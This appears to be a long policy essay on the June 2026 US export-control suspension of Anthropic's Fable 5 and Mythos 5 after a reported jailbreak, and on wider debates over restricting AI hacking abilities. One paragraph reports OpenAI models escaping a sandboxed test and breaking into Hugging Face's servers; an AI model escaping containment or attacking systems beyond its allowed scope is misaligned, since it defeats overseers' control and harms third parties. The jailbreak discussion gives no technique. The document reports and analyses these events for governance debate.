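Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides describe the calls differently. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company brushed off the government's concerns, and a senior official said the company claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By that account, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. All of these sources are anonymous, so the public record does not show who is right.

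The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its central demand was that Anthropic get a separate licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but the letter cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

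### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Most export rules apply to anyone who sells a listed product, but the Commerce Department can also restrict a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter privately tells the company that certain transactions now require a licence because of a particular risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

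The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, export law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. Because the letter explicitly included deemed exports, Anthropic could not let even its own foreign employees use the models.

To obey the letter and keep the models running, Anthropic would have had to know the legal status of every user. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreigners live in the United States. Asking users their nationality would not have been enough either, since export rules generally do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. For a business customer, Anthropic might know which company was paying but not which employee was using the model.

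The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so suspending access for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening. Reddie, a policy scholar at Berkeley, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order's drawbacks visible, since American customers lost the models too.

A narrower order banning only Chinese users would have added little to Anthropic's existing refusal to sell Claude in China, and a Chinese intelligence service could have signed up through another country. This is the best argument for a worldwide rule. But the service could also use an American's account or a company registered in Delaware, which no rule about nationality would cover.

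### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government had a plausible reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a method that removed Fable's safeguards completely would have given every subscriber one of the world's strongest hacking tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis critical of the letter, accepts that public information about the models gave a factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence services. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

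The main dispute is about how much Amazon's method unlocked. Most of the technical details come from Anthropic.

| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The method opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Administration officials, through Fox Business | Fox Business reports that five other companies also found a workaround |
| The method got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one | Anthropic | None of the officials' public statements describes the output in such detail |
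| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws | Anthropic, from its own tests | A former Facebook security chief reached a similar view |
| All eight other models tested could write the same exploit code | Anthropic, from its own tests | No independent repetition |
| The government gave only spoken evidence at first | Anthropic | The letter gave no technical reasons, according to Bloomberg |

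The outside expert in the table is Alex Stamos, now at the AI security company Corridor. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models already presented. Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis.

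Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that taking Fable 5 offline could not have kept the particular results in Amazon's report from anyone. The eight models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap, and a Chinese model, from Moonshot, that no American order could withdraw. On the severity scale that Anthropic proposed at the end of June, a jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain if existing tools can do the same. That principle is sound, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in it.

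The tests do not show the jailbreak's full potential. If it lets the model find easy flaws in a demonstration, it might also let the model find hard ones. Ruling this out would require trying the jailbreak on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and counting how many the model completes. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account does not include such a test.

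The officials' explanation also fits the letter poorly. The senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and people in the administration felt the company could have avoided them by engaging more deeply. A government may reasonably trust a model less if its developer is slow to fix problems, but the legal basis for the controls was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. That risk does not depend on how a company responds to officials.

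Nobody had specified how bad a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. This argument is self-interested but hard to dispute, because the UK's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every model it had tested. Reddie similarly argues that requiring perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all.

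### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

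The stronger model therefore came back first, while Fable 5 remained offline. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users, though critics found it odd. Officials could identify each organisation on the Mythos list and remove it, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic has published its own description of them:

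- Government testers get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- Anthropic tells the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its threat reports before publication.
- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research and testing.
- Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

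As part of the settlement, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The company said researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The new classifier interrupted more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging.

Anthropic says some of these commitments reflect work it was already doing. Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns by 26 June. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the suspension made the models safer or mainly gave the government more influence over the next launch.

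### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI was negotiating with the same officials. O'Brien reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers. The Next Web (2026) called it the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list, with officials approving each customer, according to Bloomberg.

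OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted the government's request because this seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. It did not want the arrangement to become the norm, saying that such limits kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for attacks but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

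The limited release seems to have been short. By 18 July, Willison was arguing in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that competition from Sol had forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans. This suggests that ordinary customers could use Sol by then.

An incident in July also showed a limit of restricting which customers can use a model. Sol and other OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. A list of approved customers would not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

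### A rulebook that few people can read

The White House finished its review framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and the companies invited to a meeting there agreed to it. But the White House decided not to publish the text, even though the executive order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

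Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models.

The government has good reason to keep the test secret, because a published test would show attackers which skills worry it most and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The same reasoning does not apply to the rules on how long a review takes, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner or how a developer can object to a decision, since publishing them would not help any attacker.

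Secrecy is also unfair to smaller developers. Large companies agreed to the framework and know what it says, while Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models it covered. A small company can't plan a launch if it doesn't know how long the delay will last or what conditions apply. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

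Another criticism is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money. NIST, the government's standards institute, would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but it would make security judgements easier to tell from political ones.

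The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reviews could also create a security risk by gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, making those systems an attractive target. It adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

After June, few large American developers are likely to decline an invitation to cooperate, because they have seen that the Commerce Department can close a model overnight. The invitation carries an implicit threat, which is why Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

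It is hard to say whether the reviews have improved security. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September, and Anthropic has released two more Fable models since the summer. Because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found problems in these models that the developers had missed.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union and California have rules that apply before anything goes wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it describes one way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets those duties. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

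| | EU code of practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Security duty | Set a security goal that covers at least outside attackers other than states, and insiders, then protect the weights accordingly | Publish a plan that includes how the company secures unreleased weights, and follow it |
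| Reporting | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights, normally within five days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The state attorney general enforces the law, but no agency approves the plan |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
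| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, the Commission can demand it | No |

The EU code is more specific about security. It calls on companies to know which devices hold unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, limit who can reach them and screen staff who have access. The attackers that companies must, at a minimum, plan for resemble those in RAND's SL3. Companies must also consider any other attackers they expect, which for a frontier developer should include states. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

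California lets each developer decide how much protection to provide. A developer with a weak plan complies if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out. The requirement still has some value, because customers and journalists can compare the plans, and a developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own.

For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. A large developer could treat California's fine as a minor expense, although the damage to its reputation might cost more.

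California's reporting duty also has a high threshold. According to KQED, it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Likewise, if a foreign state stole a model's weights, the company would not have to tell California until the theft hurt someone, and by then the thief might have been running the copy for months.

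Both laws use computing power as their first test, and better algorithms are weakening that test. The training figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published on 4 December suggest that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below California's limit. The EU's limit is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, so the EU rules should stay relevant longer.

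Neither set of rules would have led to the events of June. California cannot order a company to withdraw a model. The Commission can, but the company normally has a chance to respond first, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. This process is fairer but slower, and a government might not have weeks to hold hearings if a jailbreak really were letting criminals attack power grids. A government could still act quickly by issuing an emergency order that expires after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials give written evidence to the company and an independent reviewer.

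### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown identifies a problem with each step from those grounds to the order.

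Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not name any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A January 2025 rule had treated a model's weights, but not the model itself, as controlled technology.

**Access as an export.** In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the technology or source code. Companies still rely on those opinions. The House had also passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it. In its November rule on rented chips, the bureau avoided the question.

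The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. It had never before been used to require licences worldwide, including for a hospital in Canada or a student from Norway.

Courts often defer to governments on national security, so these objections might have failed. But they show that the order relied on a new interpretation of the law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this interpretation as extending export law to the "mere usage" of AI models. Under a broad reading, any American company that offers an AI product for finding software flaws could receive a similar letter.

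Anthropic had a few hours' **notice** between the first calls and the order, and its customers had none. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen for the government to restore access.

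Decisions under the 2018 act are hard to appeal because the act exempts most of them from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. A challenger has to argue something more basic, such as that the government exceeded its authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made that argument in a lawsuit, but the government lifted the controls before the month ended, and a court may see little point in ruling on an order that no longer applies. If the court doesn't rule, the department could use the same interpretation again without any judge having examined it.

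Export law allows a more predictable option. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could define the technical abilities that concern it and publish a temporary control on every developer. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. A licensing law passed by Congress would settle the question of authority, but developers might challenge parts of it as restricting free speech.

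### Equal treatment and access for allies

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months before the letter. The company had wanted extra limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed (Fortune, 2026). Just Security noted that this history led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. The four House members asked whether the department had tested competing models, including open ones, against the same standard.

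Officials restricted OpenAI's model too, which is evidence that they weren't simply retaliating against Anthropic. But they made a request to OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Timing could explain much of this difference, since OpenAI was able to negotiate before launch, while Anthropic had already released its models. The government could have settled the question by publishing its tests of both companies' models. Because it didn't, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, could fairly complain that, with "No law. No process. No oversight," officials were choosing company by company who got access.

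Foreign customers had even less influence over the outcome. The list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, although Anthropic had begun giving its security models to partners in more than 15 countries that same month. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. Under the June controls, a European power company needed American permission to use the model that might have found its weaknesses before an attacker did.

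The framework has not clearly solved this problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was uncertain in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, and Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an open question in October. Britain has the most to offer in return, because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the framework delays Britain's access to models, the United States would lose one of the few outside teams able to find a serious jailbreak before attackers do.

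## When is restriction worth what it costs?

When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June, nobody had published a method for weighing the attacks the order might prevent against the work it would interrupt. The best theory of that trade-off comes from an earlier dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a weakness helps people fix it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model to show that the delay was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the argument from computer security also holds for AI.

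### When disclosure helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from each other. They also gain little if they can't understand it or lack whatever else an attack requires. Attackers can sometimes exploit defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to evade it.

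Defenders may already have the knowledge too. If they don't, publication helps them only if people start working on a solution, a solution exists, and it can reach everyone at risk. The table applies these factors to a software flaw that its maker can patch and to a method of making a virus that has no vaccine.

| Factor | Patchable software flaw | Virus with no vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Less often, because it takes a scientific discovery |
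| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone also publishes attack code | Only with laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
| Do defenders already know? | Often not, since a program can hide many flaws | They know the general danger, but perhaps not this method |
| Who would work on a fix? | The software's maker, often with outside help | A few specialised laboratories |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually within weeks, and it removes the flaw | Perhaps only after years of research, or never |
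| How does the fix reach people? | Often through automatic updates | Through factories, clinics and individual consent |

A researcher who finds a software flaw should tell the software's maker, wait for a patch and then publish. But publishing a method for making a dangerous virus would help attackers and do little for defenders beyond warning them. The same holds for nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from nuclear weapons.

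A publication most helps people who can use the knowledge in it but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A leading state laboratory may not need the help, and a complete novice can't use it. Who falls in the zone depends on what a developer releases. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups, finished code helps less capable ones, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model. An AI agent that carries out an attack itself extends the zone to people with almost no skill.

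Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse more often in AI than in computer security, because AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals impersonated a company's chief executive by phone using a synthetic voice. The argument applies better to the concerns of 2020 than to today's concern about automated hacking, which mostly targets software that someone can repair. Even so, a flaw that might be fixed within days in a web browser can remain for years in a water plant's control system.

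They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That test conflicts with judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. It works well when most developers might follow it, because without it each can use the others as an excuse. It is less useful to a developer whose rival has already released an equivalent model and can't take it back.

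Their theory covers only security. A release that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worthwhile if it does enough good in other areas, so deciding when to release has to include those benefits.

### A worked example of release timing

Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected defenders and has to decide when to release it to everyone. All the numbers here are illustrative. Wide release would yield 10 units of benefit a month. Misuse would cost 14 units a month at first, and this cost would halve every three months as defenders patch flaws, whether or not the public had the model:

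monthly cost of misuse = 14 × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the number of months since defenders got the model, and h is the number of months the cost takes to halve. The developer should wait while misuse would cost more than 10 units a month. Release breaks even when:

t = h × log₂(14 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.485 × h

| | Cost halves every 3 months | Cost halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Release breaks even after | 1.5 months | 5.8 months |
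| Total saved by waiting until then instead of releasing at once | 2.8 units | 11 units |
| Total lost by waiting a full year instead of releasing at break-even | 66 units | 10 units |

Waiting a year is a far worse mistake than releasing at once if defenders patch quickly, but the two mistakes are about equally bad if defenders patch slowly.

If an equivalent open model appears at month 4, the developer in the fast case should have released its own model long before. In the slow case, misuse would still cause about 11 units of harm a month, so without the open model the developer would have waited another 1.8 months. Waiting longer now achieves little, because attackers can download the open model. The restriction was still worthwhile, since its first four months saved about 10 of the 11 units that waiting until break-even would have saved.

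The actual interval has been similar. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

The speed of patching is much less certain. According to Anthropic's ledger, only about 12% of reported open-source flaws had been fixed by the end of November. Because new reports kept arriving, we can't calculate a halving time from that figure, but three months looks optimistic for volunteer-maintained software.

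The calculation also leaves out things that could change the answer. It assumes that misuse does steady harm, although the worst harms would be rare disasters. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of a disaster that does 14,000 units of harm also averages 14 units a month, but a society might reasonably give up much more than that to avoid it. If nobody can develop a defence, as with some viruses, the harm may never halve, and then no release date would be good.

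It also leaves out the option of partial access. A public version with safeguards, such as Fable 5, provides much of the benefit while the dangerous abilities stay restricted, so less is lost by waiting to remove the safeguards. Wide release might bring in more defenders and speed up patching, or it might help attackers find new methods. A developer whose estimates prove wrong can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, so developers should require stronger evidence before publishing weights. The people who benefit from an early release may not be the people attackers harm.

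### Three earlier attempts at control

**Cryptography** is the closest precedent for controlling software. For about two decades from the late 1970s, the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that the controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption. But determined users, who probably worried the agencies most, still got it.

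Under US export controls on encryption, American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Standards also came to include weak "export-grade" encryption, which left security holes for the people the policy was meant to protect, long after the government had dropped most of the controls. In 2023, researchers found vulnerabilities linked to this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use.

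Restrictions on encryption worked best while people outside government accepted their purpose. In 1979, the NSA began discussing its concerns with universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research. Support faded as businesses came to need encryption and felt excluded from decisions. The White House's review framework may also struggle to keep outside support because it is unpublished.

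The comparison between encryption and AI fails in two ways. Encryption is mainly protective, while a frontier model can be used to attack as well as defend. Training a frontier model also takes a data centre, whereas encryption methods are small enough that protesters printed one on a T-shirt. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, governments face much the same problem they had with encryption software.

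Nuclear secrecy failed quickly against America's strongest rival. American law classified information about weapon design from the moment anyone created it, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Controls on nuclear materials, backed by treaties and inspections, worked better. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

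Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and sometimes military confrontation. The American Atoms for Peace programme, which shared nuclear technology for peaceful uses, probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also created important parts of today's inspection system. AI differs because a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

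Scientists studying dangerous pathogens have at times restricted their own work. In 1974, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. The Asilomar conference replaced the pause with safety rules the next year. In January 2012, influenza researchers stopped experiments on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread more easily between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause but extended it to about a year. The US government withheld funding from similar work between 2014 and 2017.

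The scientists covered by these pauses largely observed them, which delayed research that might also have helped people prepare for outbreaks. But the pauses could not bind everyone. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite regulations and public warnings. Other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it.

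The biologists of 1974 belonged to a fairly small community and faced little commercial pressure. An AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. The precedent therefore supports voluntary pauses on narrow, clearly dangerous experiments more than it supports an industry-wide pause.

### Nonproliferation and its three levers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states, much as they do with uranium. It recommends sharing a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If a technology favours attackers but the harm would stay local, the paper considers the right policy debatable.

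They place AI that could help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in the restricted class. A cure usually takes longer to develop than the pathogen it treats. Operators of power and water systems may leave flaws unpatched for years because they can't shut the systems down, or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Governments would have three levers:

- **Compute security** keeps track of advanced chips through licences and inspections. Chips could also check their own location and disable themselves if someone smuggles them abroad.
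- **Information security** protects model weights and research ideas from terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them.
- **AI security** combines safeguards in the models with identity checks, so that approved virologists can still get help. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if their models contributed to mass harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not try to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. They think the effort would take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. They worry more about public release, and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival states. Any country that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect others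 to sabotage its data centres.

A plan that accepts some theft by states avoids the worst burdens of SL5. But a model stolen by a state could later leak to the terrorists the plan is meant to stop, so the two threats are harder to separate than the plan assumes.

The case for nonproliferation is strongest in biology, where one attack could kill millions and defences take years to develop. It is weaker for hacking, because much of what the plan would restrict is already public.

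### Wide access and stronger defences

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies that the plan would become ever more intrusive and less effective the longer it lasted. Governments can hope to control who builds the most advanced model at any given time, because it needs a great many chips. But a model that can help a novice to engineer smallpox gets cheaper to build every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

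Toner would treat the months or years before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery after an attack. Toner supports short delays to lengthen the buffer, so Toner's dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues is mainly about whether restriction can last. Toner concedes that very fast progress could overwhelm this strategy, and doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

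In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that restrictions block beneficial uses and become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI. They want society to adapt to advanced AI as well as restrict it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw on the history of automated bug-finding tools. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The precedent is encouraging, but it covers only part of what AI models can do, since a model can also write the exploit and carry out the rest of the attack.

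Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They blame the lack of investment on slow government, because many agencies have to cooperate to improve defences, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. This slowness is also a problem for their own proposal, because if governments allow wide access but never pay for better defences, attackers benefit and the public gets little protection.

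Some security specialists think it is already too late to restrict hacking tools. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies believe they can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

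A wave of critical software flaws in October, which some called "Black October", then tested the optimists' view. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Emergency security teams were under strain, but Lambert took their response as a sign that the system was working. It is too early to tell whether that is right, because many disclosures can mean either that defenders are finding old flaws or that attackers soon will. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had earlier raised the harder question of which flaws will never be fixed, however long defenders have a model to themselves.

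### Slowing capability gains

Another option is to develop dangerous abilities more slowly, so that there is less to guard. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would give all defenders more time, including those no company would choose for early access. It would also delay the benefits of better models, such as new drugs and tools that find software flaws.

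The usual objection to a treaty is that rivals would cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, and that a treaty is worthless if nobody can verify it. Some verification is possible today because large data centres are visible, but it will get harder if developers can train dangerous models with fewer chips. Toner is more hopeful about using chip security features to check an agreement between the United States and China than to stop terrorists.

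Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage, which they expect would also delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. This requires no treaty, but a government could mistake an accident at a data centre for an attack, or respond to sabotage with force. A verified agreement would be safer if states could negotiate one.

### The risk of government control

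In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht worries about what a successful restriction would do to political power. Leicht expects the American government to tighten its control of frontier AI through a series of reasonable steps. Officials would first ask whether users can remove an open model's safeguards, then whether customers can jailbreak or distil a closed one, and then whether a spy could steal it. Companies could only answer that the risk is small or that an attack would take time, which wouldn't satisfy an intelligence agency.

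Kapoor and Narayanan point out that courts and officials eventually rolled back the encryption controls, and conclude that governments shouldn't automatically resort to extraordinary restrictions on a new technology. Leicht thinks AI is much easier to restrict than encryption was, because it needs data centres and enormous investment. A government could use the most advanced AI to monitor chips and stop others from catching up. If so, the main danger is that controls succeed and let a few officials decide who may use the technology.

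Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and wants to divide the power to manage them. Civilian agencies would share decisions with intelligence agencies, Congress would pass at least a basic law, and independent evaluators would build up more expertise than the state has. Whistleblowers would get protection, and a separate body would investigate accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. These measures would weaken security only slightly, although independent evaluators would need access to sensitive information, which would give spies more people and systems to target.

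The June order supports part of this forecast. The government lifted its controls after 18 days, but Anthropic's promise to give it earlier access to new models outlasted the order.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate.

| Position | Central factual belief | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Dangerous abilities favour attackers, and governments can keep them scarce | Equivalent open models keep appearing within months |
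| Wide access and stronger defences | Abilities will spread anyway, and defenders can adapt in time | Serious attacks increase faster than defenders can respond |
| Slowing capability gains | Rival states can agree to slow down and verify compliance | Developers can train dangerous models in small, hidden facilities |
| Dividing control | Governments can lock AI down and are unlikely to give up the power | Open models keep spreading, or officials regularly drop controls when a risk passes |

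Toner and Leicht disagree most sharply about whether a government can stop AI from getting cheaper for everyone else. So far the evidence on hacking favours Toner, since open models have kept within months of closed ones. But the US government has not yet seriously tried to prevent this. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so an American attempt would probably also need Beijing's cooperation.

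There is less evidence for biology. If AI gives novices little help with laboratory work, tight restrictions mostly burden scientists. If the next models make that work feasible for novices, defenders may have no equivalent of a software patch, and even a few months' delay could be valuable. Better trials and tests of defences could narrow this disagreement, but they can't settle how much everyday benefit people should give up to avoid a small chance of mass death. Leicht would accept considerably more misuse so that more of the world could use frontier AI, and someone who agreed with every factual claim in *Locked Down* could still reject that tradeoff.
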